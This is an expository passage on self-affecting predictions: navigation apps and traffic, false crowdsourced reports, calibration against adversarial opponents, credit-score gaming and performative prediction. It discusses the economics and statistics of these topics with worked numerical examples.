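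Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), which simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took routes from several services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and varied the share of vehicles that followed them from none to all. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell when a small share of vehicles followed the recommended routes. Emissions in Rome were lowest when 20% of vehicles followed Bing's routes, or when 40% followed Google's. At higher shares the benefit shrank and then reversed, until emissions exceeded the level without an app by 9.1% for Bing and 2.2% for Google. But in Milan, Google's and TomTom's routes cut emissions by 19–22% even when every vehicle followed them. The effect of an app therefore depends on the city, and especially on whether the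 roads it favours have spare capacity.

In the same simulations, traffic moved towards highways and other main roads as more vehicles followed the apps, which complicates the common complaint that apps flood side streets. These main roads make up about 6% of the network, but in Florence their share of emissions rose from 17.6% to 36.3%. The number of road segments that at least one vehicle used fell by up to 14%. However, the researchers asked the services for routes on future dates, so the routes reflected typical traffic and not live conditions. The simulations therefore can't show what happens when an app diverts drivers around a sudden accident.

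Most of the evidence about side streets comes from residents and local officials. CBS News' *Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting their quiet neighborhood* describes lines of cars stretching for blocks along one residential street as drivers try to reach an interstate. The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* reports that a city councilman in Brookhaven, Georgia, counted 45,000 extra cars a day on some residential streets. But he blamed population growth for the traffic and said the apps had shown drivers options they wouldn't otherwise have known about. Residents have a real problem, but it's unclear how much of it the apps caused, because nobody could count the cars that would have come without them.

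*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports an experiment in which Google changed its app's routing in ten American cities over six months. In each city, Google picked about 100 road segments that were often congested. On some days the app steered drivers away from these segments when another route took about as long, and on other days it gave its usual advice. The change affected under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all the roads that gained or lost traffic.

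These gains are small, and Google's own engineers reported them, but alternating the days makes it unlikely that something else caused them. The experiment shows that an app can move traffic some way towards the better split in the two-road example, provided drivers lose very little time. It doesn't show whether a city would be better off without navigation apps. Unlike the app in the two-road example, Google chose its routing rule for its effect on traffic, which makes it a Stackelberg leader, while the drivers still only wanted to reach their destinations.

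Rerouting can help residents when traffic is already in their village. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated detour traffic in the Swiss village of Schattdorf and found less nitrogen dioxide around homes when some vehicles switched to faster streets. Most of the improvement came from rerouting just 5% of vehicles every six minutes. The result comes from a single simulation run of a village with several parallel streets, and a village with one main road would gain little.

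### Barrels, false reports and a handcart of phones

Residents who want less traffic can change the road itself. Officials in Portland, Oregon, put barrels on parts of a bicycle route to keep out through traffic, and the apps soon stopped recommending it. In 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, barred non-residents from its side streets during rush hours, with fines of $200, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Jersey town closes streets to reduce traffic congestion due to apps*. The Dutch municipality of Altena has introduced similar morning closures in four villages, according to Joop's *Gps-navigatie maakt wegen en straten onveiliger, jaagt overheid op kosten*. In the terms used for credit scores, this counts as improvement, because the street really has become a worse shortcut and the app should stop recommending it.

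Residents who file false traffic reports are gaming the predictor, because they change its data without changing conditions on the road. Hendrix (2016), in *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze at war*, describes Timothy Connor, who lived on a quiet street in Takoma Park, Maryland. During months of roadworks nearby, the navigation app Waze helped send several hundred extra cars an hour past his house. Every rush hour he reported a crash, a speed trap or some other obstacle that didn't exist. By his own account this did little, and within two weeks his reports stopped appearing on the map. Neighbours in Los Angeles tried filing the same false report together to make it more credible. Waze said that such tricks don't work for long, because other drivers soon contradict the false reports, and that it suspends users it suspects of tampering.

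The German artist Simon Weckert misled Google Maps without typing in any report. He pulled a handcart of 99 second-hand phones along streets in Berlin, according to The New Daily's *Berlin artist uses handcart full of smartphones to trick Google Maps’ traffic* (2020). The app treated the slow cluster of phones as a traffic jam and turned nearly empty streets red on the map. NDTV cautioned at the time that Weckert had shared few details and might have faked the video. Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* explains that he got the idea from a May Day demonstration, where the app had mistaken a crowd for a jam. The demonstrators had not intended to mislead the app.

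Weckert wanted the map to be wrong because he hoped to make people question how much they trust it. Connor only wanted drivers to go elsewhere, so a true report of a fallen tree would have suited him just as well.

Software alone can fake a traffic jam. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) showed that simulated vehicles, which they called "ghost riders", could create false jams on Waze and make the app reroute a user. They ran their tests on empty roads, mostly in the small hours, and stopped whenever a real user came near. Their false accident reports on Waze also appeared on Google Maps, but their false jams did not. Simulated vehicles could override real ones, because Waze gave more weight to the speed of the larger group. Counting the vehicles that agree is therefore a poor defence when one person can create many vehicles.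 These results are about a decade old, so they don't show how easily anyone could fool either app today.

### What a false report is worth

A false report diverts drivers only because apps act on true ones. Suppose only 100 drivers set out in a quiet hour, and all of them use the back road, which takes 14 minutes when it's clear and 90 when it's blocked. The highway still takes 30. The back road is really blocked on 5 mornings in 100, and someone reports it each time. If nobody lies, the app's company should send everyone to the highway whenever a report comes in, and the average journey takes 14.8 minutes.

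If residents also report invented blockages on 10 of the other 95 mornings, only a third of the reports are true. Drivers who ignored them would still take 39.3 minutes on average, so the company should keep sending everyone to the highway, and the residents get ten quiet mornings. If the residents lie on 20 mornings, only a fifth of the reports are true. Drivers who ignored them would then take 29.2 minutes on average, slightly less than on the highway, so the company should ignore the reports.

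Residents then gain nothing from false reports, but drivers can no longer benefit from true ones. On the five mornings with a real blockage, drivers wait behind it, and their average journey over all 100 mornings rises to 17.8 minutes, three minutes longer than it would be if residents didn't file false reports.

Ignoring every report can't last either, because the residents would then have no reason to keep inventing them. The remaining reports would be true, so the company should act on them again, which would give the residents a reason to lie again. Unlike the app in the drivers' game, the company is now a player, because its best policy depends on how often residents lie, and their best policy depends on how often it acts on reports. If lying takes some effort, the equilibrium is in mixed strategies. The residents lie on about 19 mornings in 100, and the company acts on just enough reports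 for the benefit of lying to match the effort. Drivers still average 17.8 minutes, exactly as they would if the app accepted no reports.

Real apps can do better than this because they can check reports against the speed of passing cars. A Waze spokesperson told MyNorthwest that anyone driving down a street at 30 miles an hour shows that it is open. Companies have an interest in saying that cheating fails, but other evidence supports the claim. Weckert's false jam reportedly disappeared when another vehicle using Maps drove past. Connor once counted a car every two seconds on his street, so there were plenty of phones whose speeds could disprove his reports. Residents have the most reason to lie when their street is busy, which is also when a lie is easiest to disprove. But if a false report succeeds, it diverts some of the drivers who would have disproved it.

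An error on the map can still last for days. In September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed part of the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent drivers down a single-track lane. According to Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, the disruption lasted from Friday to Monday, and one resident's ten-minute trip between two hamlets took nearly 45 minutes. Google blamed a technical problem, and there is no sign that anyone had faked a report. But a successful false report can divert traffic onto a neighbouring street in the same way. If the residents there responded with false reports of their own, the two streets would be playing against each other as well as against the company.

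Wang and colleagues proposed a way to make lying harder without distrusting everyone equally. When two phones are physically close, the app would create an authenticated record, and over time real phones would build up a dense network of these records. Simulated vehicles can't meet anyone, so they could connect to that network only through their owner's few real phones. The company could then look for large groups with suspiciously few links to everyone else. The defence worked in large simulations, but it might still disadvantage some honest drivers. Someone who lives in a remote area and rarely passes another user would also have few records, so the app might give her reports less weight.

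## A forecaster facing an opponent who wants the forecast to fail

The simplest case of second-order reflexivity is an agent who cares only about making a prediction wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani considered this case in the paper where they proved that a correct public forecast normally exists. Harel reports that they compared it to matching coins when one player has to show his coin before the other chooses. The first player always loses, so they concluded that no correct public forecast is possible in this case.

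Harel turns the comparison into a game with two stages. A scientist publishes a forecast P of some quantity v. An agent who fully controls v sees the forecast and then chooses v. The scientist gets 1 if v equals P and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent gets the reverse. Whatever the scientist publishes, the agent does better by choosing some other value, so the forecast fails in every subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing plans at any point the game could reach. There are many of these equilibria, because the scientist gets 0 with any forecast and the agent can choose any value except P.

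### Hiding the forecast

Now suppose both players choose at the same time. The scientist writes "rain" or "dry" on a card, and the agent, who controls the weather, picks one without seeing the card. If the scientist writes "rain" with probability f and the agent makes it rain with probability a, the forecast is right with probability

fa + (1 − f)(1 − a).

When f is one half, the forecast has a one-half chance of being right whatever the agent does. If f is 0.6, an agent who knows this will keep the weather dry, and the forecast will be right only 40% of the time. So, as in matching coins, both should choose at random with equal chances. With ten possible outcomes, the same reasoning gives the scientist one chance in ten of being right.

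Better data would not help in either game. A scientist who publishes her forecast first loses every time, however much she knows about clouds. If she tossed a coin and kept the result secret, she would be right half the time without knowing anything about them. But nobody can plan around a forecast that stays secret until the event.

She could instead publish a probability. Under the quadratic scoring rule described earlier for election forecasts, a 50% forecast of rain scores 0.5 whether or not it rains. A 70% forecast scores 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it doesn't, and an opponent who has seen it will keep the weather dry. So 50% is her best forecast against this opponent, though it gives the public no information about tomorrow's weather.

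### Why a fixed rule can't stay calibrated

A single day's weather can't show that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was wrong, but a long record can show whether the forecaster is calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) measures this with a calibration score. Each probability the forecaster has used, such as 70%, is compared with the share of days given that forecast on which it rained. The score is the average distance between the two, weighted by how often the forecaster used each probability, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero.

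In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid, commenting on a paper by David Oakes, described an opponent who can defeat any forecaster by following a fixed rule. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, reproduces the rule. The opponent makes an event, such as rain, happen when the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. A forecast of 40% is therefore always followed by rain and is off by 60 points, while a forecast of 50% is always followed by a dry day and is off by 50. No forecast has a smaller error, so the forecaster's calibration score never falls below 50 points, however many forecasts she makes and however much she learns.

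The forecaster needs to choose her forecast at random and keep it hidden until the opponent has acted. If she follows a fixed rule instead, an opponent who knows the rule and the past weather can work out the forecast even if it is sealed in an envelope. Hiding a random choice is also necessary because the opponent could otherwise wait for the announcement before acting.

### A random forecast that the opponent can't see yet

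Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in a 1998 paper that a forecaster who does both can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. According to Hart, journals repeatedly rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result could not be true, and it appeared seven years after the first technical report.

Hart found a short proof in 1995. In it, a forecaster plays against a "rainmaker" who decides each day whether it rains. The rainmaker remembers all past weather and forecasts. He may also know the forecaster's method, including the probability with which she will announce each figure today, but he doesn't know which figure she has drawn.

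Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may be random. Each day she can calculate the chance of rain from the strategy and the history so far, and announce it rounded to the nearest allowed figure. If the allowed figures are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, rounding changes her forecast by at most 5 percentage points.

Luck adds another error, because it may not rain on exactly 70% of the days that have a 70% chance of rain. Hart shows that with N allowed figures and T days, the expected error from luck is at most ½√(N/T). After N³ days this is no more than 1/(2N), which is also the largest possible rounding error. So with ten figures and 1,000 days, each error adds at most 5 percentage points, and her expected calibration score is at most 10 points.

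In reality, the forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy. Hart solves this problem with the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem applies to games in which each player has a finite number of strategies and can choose among them at random. It implies that if the forecaster has a good enough reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use, she also has a single mixed strategy that is good enough against all of them.

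Hart points out that it is usually a mistake to infer that one answer works for every case because each case has an answer. For example, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The inference also fails in matching coins if the players can't randomise, because each face has a matching reply but no single face matches both. It is valid in some special settings, including finite games with mixed strategies.

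The forecaster can therefore keep her expected error within 10 points over 1,000 days without knowing anything about the rainmaker. Hart's bound guarantees an expected error within 1 point only after a million days, or about 2,700 years. Hart cites a result by Qiao and Valiant (2021) that the guaranteed error can't shrink faster than roughly T to the power −0.472, where T is the number of days. Even at that rate, cutting the error to a tenth would take about 130 times as many days.

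### How the random choice works

The minimax proof shows that a calibrated strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Hart refers to Foster and Hart (2022), *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, for the simplest explicit method. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a trick in which the forecaster chooses at random between two nearby figures. Perdomo and Recht trace the trick to a 1999 paper by Foster and use it to forecast quantities, but it also works for rain.

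Suppose the allowed figures are 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. For each figure, the forecaster keeps a running gap, which is the number of rainy days on which she used it minus the number she should have expected. The gap can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%. So either some figure has no gap, and she can announce it, or there is a figure with a positive gap just below one with a negative gap.

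Suppose it has rained on four more of her 40% days than she forecast, and on two fewer of her 50% days. She announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that each gap multiplied by its probability has the same size. The table gives the expected change in the sum of her squared gaps, which she wants to keep small.

| Today's forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
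| 40% for certain | +5.16 | −3.04 |
| 50% for certain | −1.75 | +2.25 |
| 40% with probability 1/3, 50% with probability 2/3 | +0.55 | +0.49 |

A rainmaker who knows today's forecast can always choose the weather that makes the forecaster's record worse. If he knows only the probabilities with which she picks each figure, he adds about half a unit whichever weather he chooses, because rain widens the gap at 40% but narrows the gap at 50%, and dry weather does the opposite. If she randomizes this way every day, the gaps stay small compared with the number of days, and she can reduce the remaining error by using a finer scale.

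### Defensive forecasting

Vovk and colleagues found a way to forecast in public without randomising, at the price of a slightly weaker test. They add a third player, Skeptic, who bets against the forecaster at the odds her forecasts imply. Before each forecast, Skeptic announces how much he would bet at every possible figure p. Call this amount S(p), positive for a bet on rain and negative for a bet against it. His winnings are then

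S(p)(y − p),

where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The one restriction is that S must be continuous, so Skeptic can't bet heavily at 50% and not at all at 49.999%.

The forecaster looks for a probability at which Skeptic would bet nothing. If there isn't one, S must have the same sign everywhere, because it is continuous. If Skeptic would bet on rain at every probability, she announces 100%, and he wins nothing even if it rains. If he would bet against rain at every probability, she announces 0%. Skeptic's capital therefore never grows, even if an opponent chooses the weather after reading the forecast.

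This produces calibrated forecasts when Skeptic's bets are designed to profit from bad calibration. For example, if it has rained on most of the days with forecasts near 30%, he bets on rain whenever the forecast is near 30%. Because he can't get rich this way, it must rain on about 30% of the days with such forecasts, provided there are enough of them.

Dawid's opponent can still do what he did before, but Vovk and colleagues show that the forecasts then move closer and closer to 50%. For example, it might rain whenever the forecast is 49.99% and stay dry whenever it is 50.01%. Both forecasts are badly wrong when treated separately, but if both are rounded to 50%, they match how often it rained, which was on about half the days. This is good enough for most purposes, since hardly anyone would plan differently for 49.99% and 50.01%.

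Perdomo and Recht explain that a forecaster who also wants to pass the strict test can round at random. If her scale has steps of 5 points and her method gives 52%, she announces 50% with probability 0.6 and 55% with probability 0.4, which keeps the average at 52%. But she again has to hide something from her opponent, because he must act before he learns which way she rounded.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

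Perdomo and Recht begin their survey with an even simpler test, which requires only that the average forecast match the share of days on which the event happened. A forecaster can pass it by predicting 0% on the first day, and on each later day predicting 100% if the event happened the day before and 0% if it didn't. After T days, the average forecast differs from the share of days with the event by at most 1/T.

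Suppose an opponent reads each forecast and makes the opposite happen. The forecaster says there is a 0% chance of rain and it rains, so the next day she says 100% and it stays dry. If she keeps alternating, after 100 days she has been completely wrong every time. But her average forecast is 50% and it has rained on 50 days, so she gets a perfect score on a test that compares only her average forecast with how often it rained.

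Calibration is a harder test, but an ignorant forecaster can still pass it. In a town where it rains on 30% of days in no particular order, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated without knowing anything about that day's weather. A colleague who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one is also calibrated, and far more useful. Vovk and colleagues note that even a forecaster who receives useful information each day can ignore all of it and stay calibrated.

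Perdomo and Recht give an example of a coverage test that a forecaster can pass without looking at the market. Suppose she must name a wheat price each day that the market will not exceed, and must be right on 90% of days. She can name an absurdly high price on nine days out of ten and a price of zero on the tenth, which gives her exactly 90% coverage. Perdomo and Recht conclude that some tests of this kind are too easy to game, and describe stricter ones that also check coverage within chosen groups of cases.

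A forecaster who does this is herself gaming an evaluation, because she improves her record without improving her knowledge. Hart's argument suggests that the problem is much wider than calibration. Take any test that ends after a fixed number of days and limits forecasts to a finite scale. Suppose that anyone who announces the true chances, rounded to the nearest allowed figure, would pass at least 95% of the time. The forecaster then has a good reply to any strategy of nature she knows. By the minimax theorem, she also has a single randomized strategy that passes at least 95% of the time against every strategy of nature, and she can use it without knowing anything about the chances.

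*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) lists papers by Sandroni (2003), Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) and Shmaya (2008) as generalisations of the minimax argument. The argument is powerful, but a good record still has value. The argument shows that a suitable strategy exists, but for a complicated test that strategy may be very hard to find or compute. And if rain falls at random with even chances, any calibrated forecaster will eventually say about 50%. Someone who stays calibrated over a long period while mostly saying 5% or 95% must be using some real pattern in the weather, even if it is only that wet days tend to follow wet days.

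Comparing a forecaster with others is a more demanding test than judging her alone. Perdomo and Recht give a defensive method for a forecaster who sees several experts' forecasts. With ten experts and 1,000 days, her average squared error will exceed the best expert's by at most about 0.0012. But if all ten experts are bad, she may be just as bad. They stress that such guarantees are only as good as the baseline, here the best expert, and that nothing can ensure in advance that the baseline is good.

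The forecaster may beat an expert without knowing anything about the weather, by correcting the expert's calibration errors. This is called *calibeating*. Suppose the expert says 80% on days when it rains 60% of the time and 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time. By replacing 80% with 60% and 40% with 20%, she lowers the average squared error by 0.04. Her better score is evidence that she kept good records of the expert's forecasts and the outcomes, not that she understands rain better, because all of her information about tomorrow comes from the expert.

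Defensive forecasting can still be useful when nobody is trying to defeat it. Vovk and colleagues tested one version on 1,000 random bits with equal chances of 0 and 1, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of a standard rule based on the share of ones so far. When the zeros began, its forecasts fell fairly quickly. When the ones began, they rose again but slowed near 50%. The sequence is artificial, but the test shows that correcting past errors can also help a forecaster detect a real change.

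### Do such opponents exist?

Grunberg and Modigliani thought that agents who set out to falsify a forecast did not seem "empirically important". Harel calls this hasty. He expects such agents wherever people can gain by undermining a predictor's authority, even if they have to lose something first. In his main example, described earlier, producers create a shortage to discredit a controlled price.

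Few people have as much control over an outcome as the agent in Harel's game. Suppose a candidate would normally get 52% of the vote, and 2% of the electorate, who would otherwise split evenly, agree to vote in whatever way makes the forecast most wrong. They can move the candidate's result anywhere from 51% to 53%. If the forecaster publishes 52%, the forecast will be off by at most one point. If the forecaster predicts only that the candidate will win, the group can't make the forecast wrong, because it could change the winner only in a very close race.

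Producers have a similar problem. A grower who supplies a thousandth of a country's wheat can't cause a shortage alone. If the others hold back, she does better by selling her whole crop and still getting the higher price later. Harel applies his explanation to markets with imperfect competition, where a few firms may each be large enough to cause a shortage or may find it easy to act together. His explanation is therefore more convincing for a handful of food companies than for the many growers in his illustration.

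The price-control story also fits the coin-matching game less well than Harel suggests. The growers want the economist to be wrong in one direction only. If he forecasts plenty and there is a shortage, they can argue that the price is too low. But if he forecasts a shortage, they have no reason to prove him wrong by producing more, because a full harvest would weaken their case. The economist could then publish a correct forecast, though he would be conceding much of what they want. The growers would try to make every forecast fail only if they cared more about discrediting him than about the price.

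The artist Simon Weckert, who pulled a cart of phones through Berlin, is closer to a pure opponent because he wanted Google's map to be wrong. But he changed the map's data rather than the traffic it was meant to describe, and he could do so only on the streets where he walked.

Deliberate shortages are hard to verify, as Harel admits, but their timing might help distinguish them from ordinary ones. A firm may produce less because the capped price doesn't cover the cost of making more, and it would do this even if the cap could never change. A firm that wants to discredit the cap has a reason to hold back only if someone might raise or abolish it. So if Harel is right, shortages should be worse shortly before the government reviews a cap and milder when the law fixes it for several years. Neither pattern would be conclusive, since a firm might also hold back stock before a review to sell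 it later at a higher price.

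## A credit score solved as a statistical problem and as a game

A borrower who games her credit score wants a higher score, whether or not it is accurate. Unlike an opponent who wants the forecast to fail, she leaves the lender something to learn from her file, as long as the lender accounts for her manipulation. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem with a model that can be solved by hand in a simple case. The solution shows how much a lender gains by treating borrowers as players in a game and not just as a source of data.

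### How a borrower responds to the score

Each borrower has a true quality η (the Greek letter eta), which measures how reliably she repays. The lender can't see η when she applies. It sees a feature x in her file, such as how little of her credit limit she uses, and gives her the score

y = βx + β₀.

The weight β is the number of points each unit of x adds to her score. The intercept β₀ is the same for everyone.

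If the score didn't depend on x, her file would simply show x = η. Once it does, she can push x above η without becoming more reliable, for example by moving debt to an account that the lender can't see. Suppose this costs her (x − η)²/(2γ), where γ (gamma) is her ability to game. Small changes are cheap and large ones are increasingly expensive, but a higher γ makes all of them cheaper. Each extra unit of x adds β to her score and costs her (x − η)/γ, so she stops when the two are equal:

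x = η + βγ.

Doubling the weight therefore doubles the gaming. Suppose two equally reliable borrowers have γ = 1 and γ = 3. At a weight of 1, the first adds one point to her file and the second adds three. The lender can lower the intercept by two points, the average, but it then scores the first borrower a point too low and the second a point too high.

If everyone had the same γ, the lender could subtract the right amount from every file and lose no information. Frankel and Kartik stress that their model loses information because borrowers differ in how much they game. They contrast this with work by Hennessy and Charles Goodhart, the economist behind Goodhart's law, on adjusting regression methods for manipulation. The 2020 version of that work mostly analyzes settings where manipulation destroys no information once the analyst accounts for it properly.

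Borrowers as a group gain nothing from gaming here. After the lender subtracts the average effect of gaming, a borrower of average gaming ability has the same score as if nobody had gamed, but she has spent resources on gaming. If she alone stopped, her score would fall.

### Three lenders

To keep the arithmetic simple, let η and γ be independent with a variance of 1 each, and let every lender set its intercept so that scores are right on average. The lender wants the score to be close to η and measures its loss by the average squared error. With the averages removed, the error is

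β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η,

so the loss is

L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real quality. The second is the error from gaming, and it grows quickly with β because a higher β makes borrowers inflate x more and also makes the inflated x count for more. A lender that ignored the file and gave everyone the same score would have β = 0 and a loss of 1.

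The first lender ignores gaming. It estimates its formula from files that borrowers produced before the score existed, when x equaled η, so it chooses β = 1. Its loss is then 1, so it does no better than if it gave everyone the same score.

After seeing who repays, the second lender refits by regressing quality on x in the latest files, and it uses the resulting weight next time. When borrowers respond to a weight of β, x has a variance of 1 + β², and the best weight for the resulting files is 1/(1 + β²). Starting from 1, the lender moves to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at about 0.68, where β = 1/(1 + β²) and its loss is 0.32. The loss was only 0.29 when it used 0.61, but the next refit moved it away from that weight.

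The third lender commits to a weight in advance, knowing how borrowers will respond, so it minimises L(β) directly. The slope of the loss is −2(1 − β) + 4β³, which is zero when 2β³ + β = 1. This gives a weight of about 0.59 and a loss of about 0.29.

Frankel and Kartik divide the loss into two parts. One is the error that would remain even if the lender used the best linear rule for the files it receives. The other is the extra error from using a different rule.

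| Lender | Weight | Error under the best rule for its files | Extra error from using another rule | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores gaming | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Refits until nothing changes | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The lender that commits gets better files than the lender that refits, but uses them slightly less well. Near a weight of 0.68, committing to a slightly lower weight reduces total error. If the lender lowers its weight by 0.01, borrowers game a little less, and the error from poor files falls by about 0.0064. The error from using the files imperfectly rises by only about 0.0004, because a small departure from the best rule does very little harm.

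Most of the improvement in this example comes from refitting, and commitment reduces the remaining loss by only about 9%. Commitment also cuts borrowers' spending on gaming by a quarter, though the lender's loss doesn't include that spending. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can matter far more in other cases. In some settings where the least reliable borrowers are also the best at gaming, the refitting lender does barely better than giving everyone the same score, while the committed lender is almost perfectly accurate.

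### The temptation to refit

The third lender has to keep using a weight of 0.59, even though a regression on the files it collects under that weight gives 0.74. If it switched to 0.74 before borrowers could react, its loss would fall from 0.29 to 0.26. But once borrowers adjusted their gaming to the new weight, the loss would rise to 0.37. Further refits would bring the weight to 0.68, where the loss is still higher than at 0.59.

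The second lender and its borrowers are in a Nash equilibrium, because each is responding as well as possible to the other. The third lender is a Stackelberg leader. It does better only because borrowers believe it will stick to its weight, so being able to make a binding promise helps even a lender that cares only about accuracy.

Competition may make such a promise hard to keep. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to its rivals. Borrowers' gaming depends on how banks in general use the data, so a small bank would bear the cost of restraint and get almost none of the benefit. They therefore treat the refitting outcome as a forecast for a competitive market and the committed outcome as a possible aim for government intervention. Alternatively, an intermediary could commit to a scoring formula while lenders use the score however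 they like, an approach they attribute to Ball (2020).

When a score uses several features, the argument suggests giving less weight to those that are easiest to game. In Frankel and Kartik's example, if the length of a borrower's credit history is harder to manipulate than how much of her credit limit she is using, a credit score should rely relatively more on the former and less on the latter.

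The advice can also reverse. Someone who is good at tending her file may also be good at managing money, in which case γ helps predict repayment. Suppose the lender wants to predict a weighted average of η and γ. In the example above, once γ makes up more than about 38% of that average, the lender should commit to a higher weight than the refitting lender's, because more gaming then reveals more about the average. The lender may also want borrowers to change their behaviour, if the efforts that raise x make them more reliable. Those efforts never do so in this model, but the experiments with real applicants in the next section have to measure both effects.

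### When the answer is only yes or no

Many lenders use a score only to accept or refuse an application. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for sorting people into two groups, and the Contestant sees the rule and can then change his features. The Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original features. The Contestant wants to be accepted, but not if it takes too much money or effort.

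The paper's opening example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better. Suppose it wants to admit children whose families owned more than 50 books before they heard of the rule, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to each family. If the school requires at least 51 books, every family with 12 or more will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 90, a family with 51 will buy the other 39, but a family with 50 would have to spend the whole value of the place and so won't. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted.

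The higher cut-off is accurate but expensive for families. A child whose 51 books should qualify him gets in only after his parents buy 39 more that nobody will read. The cut-off is this accurate only because every family faces the same costs. If books cost some families half as much relative to the value of a place, those families can reach 90 from as few as 11, and no single cut-off separates the children who should qualify from those who should not. As in the credit model, the errors come from differences in the ability to game.

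Hardt and colleagues prove that a Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples when the cost function is "separable". Roughly, the cost of moving must depend on the difference between a value for the new position and a value for the old one, as when someone buys books. For general costs, even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and a somewhat wrong estimate of its cost.

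### Stable and optimal models

In 2020 Perdomo and others generalised the difference between the refitting lender and the committed one to any model that affects its own data. In this example, θ in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distribution map is the lender's weight and intercept, and D(θ) is the set of files and repayment records that result from using them. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that people produce under model φ.

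A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on its own data:

θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ.

A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better after people had responded to it:

θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

The weight of 0.68 is stable and the weight of 0.59 is optimal. The definitions differ only in whether the data stay fixed while one compares models. Stability is therefore much easier to check. A lender using 0.68 can run a regression to confirm that 0.68 is best for its current files, but it can't learn from those files that 0.59 would do better. For that, it has to try another weight or have a theory of how borrowers respond.

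The earlier distinction between learning and steering also applies here. If the lender moves from 0.68 to 0.59 and borrowers don't react, its loss rises by about 0.013 because 0.59 fits the old files less well. The borrowers' reaction then lowers the loss by about 0.041, so all of the benefit comes from steering.

Perdomo and others also proved a condition under which refitting reaches a stable model. It depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The constant s limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data change. The constant c measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a higher c holds the best model more firmly in place. Refitting converges to a unique stable model if

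ε < c/s.

A change in the model moves the data at most ε times as far, and a change in the data moves the best model at most s/c times as far. Each refit therefore changes the model by at most εs/c times as much as the one before, and if εs/c is below 1, the changes shrink towards zero. The same reasoning explained why repeatedly correcting an election forecast works only when voters respond weakly enough.

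The credit model shows both results. If borrowers respond m times as strongly, then x = η + mβγ and the refitted weight is 1/(1 + m²β²). Repeated refitting converges if m is 2 or less. If m is 3, the lender eventually alternates between weights of about 0.87 and 0.13. After each high weight, the files are so inflated that the lender almost stops using them, and borrowers then have so little reason to game that the files look trustworthy again. The lender's loss alternates between about 5.2 and 0.76, whereas ignoring the files would give a steady loss of 1. A lender that commits in advance to a weight of one third avoids the cycle and has a loss of 0.56.

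### Is gaming just another response function?

The committed lender found its best weight with ordinary calculus. It needed the formula for x, but it didn't need to know what borrowers wanted. If x followed the same formula because of a habit that had nothing to do with gaming the score, the best weight would be the same. This is the main objection to treating second-order reflexivity as a separate kind. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a more structured problem within performative prediction, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list it as one of several ways to model the distribution map. Gaming may therefore be just another response function, like the voters' response to a forecast.

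The objection is correct as long as borrowers respond only to the current rule, each is too small to affect the next rule, and the lender knows or can learn how they react. A lender with many branches could learn this by trying different weights in different towns and seeing how the files change. It can then find its best weight without game theory, though game theory may explain the results.

Even then, a theory of what borrowers want can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a result by Lin and Zrnic (2024) that when data are scarce, a model of how people respond can lead to a better rule than trial and error, even if the model is somewhat wrong. But the theory can also mislead if it assumes that everyone is perfectly rational and has the same costs. Under that assumption, a tiny change in a cut-off can make a whole group change its behaviour at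 once, which is often unrealistic. They also describe work by Jagadeesan and others (2021) showing that a stable model may not exist once some people don't act strategically. The same work proposes adding noise to people's responses, which makes the conclusions less fragile.

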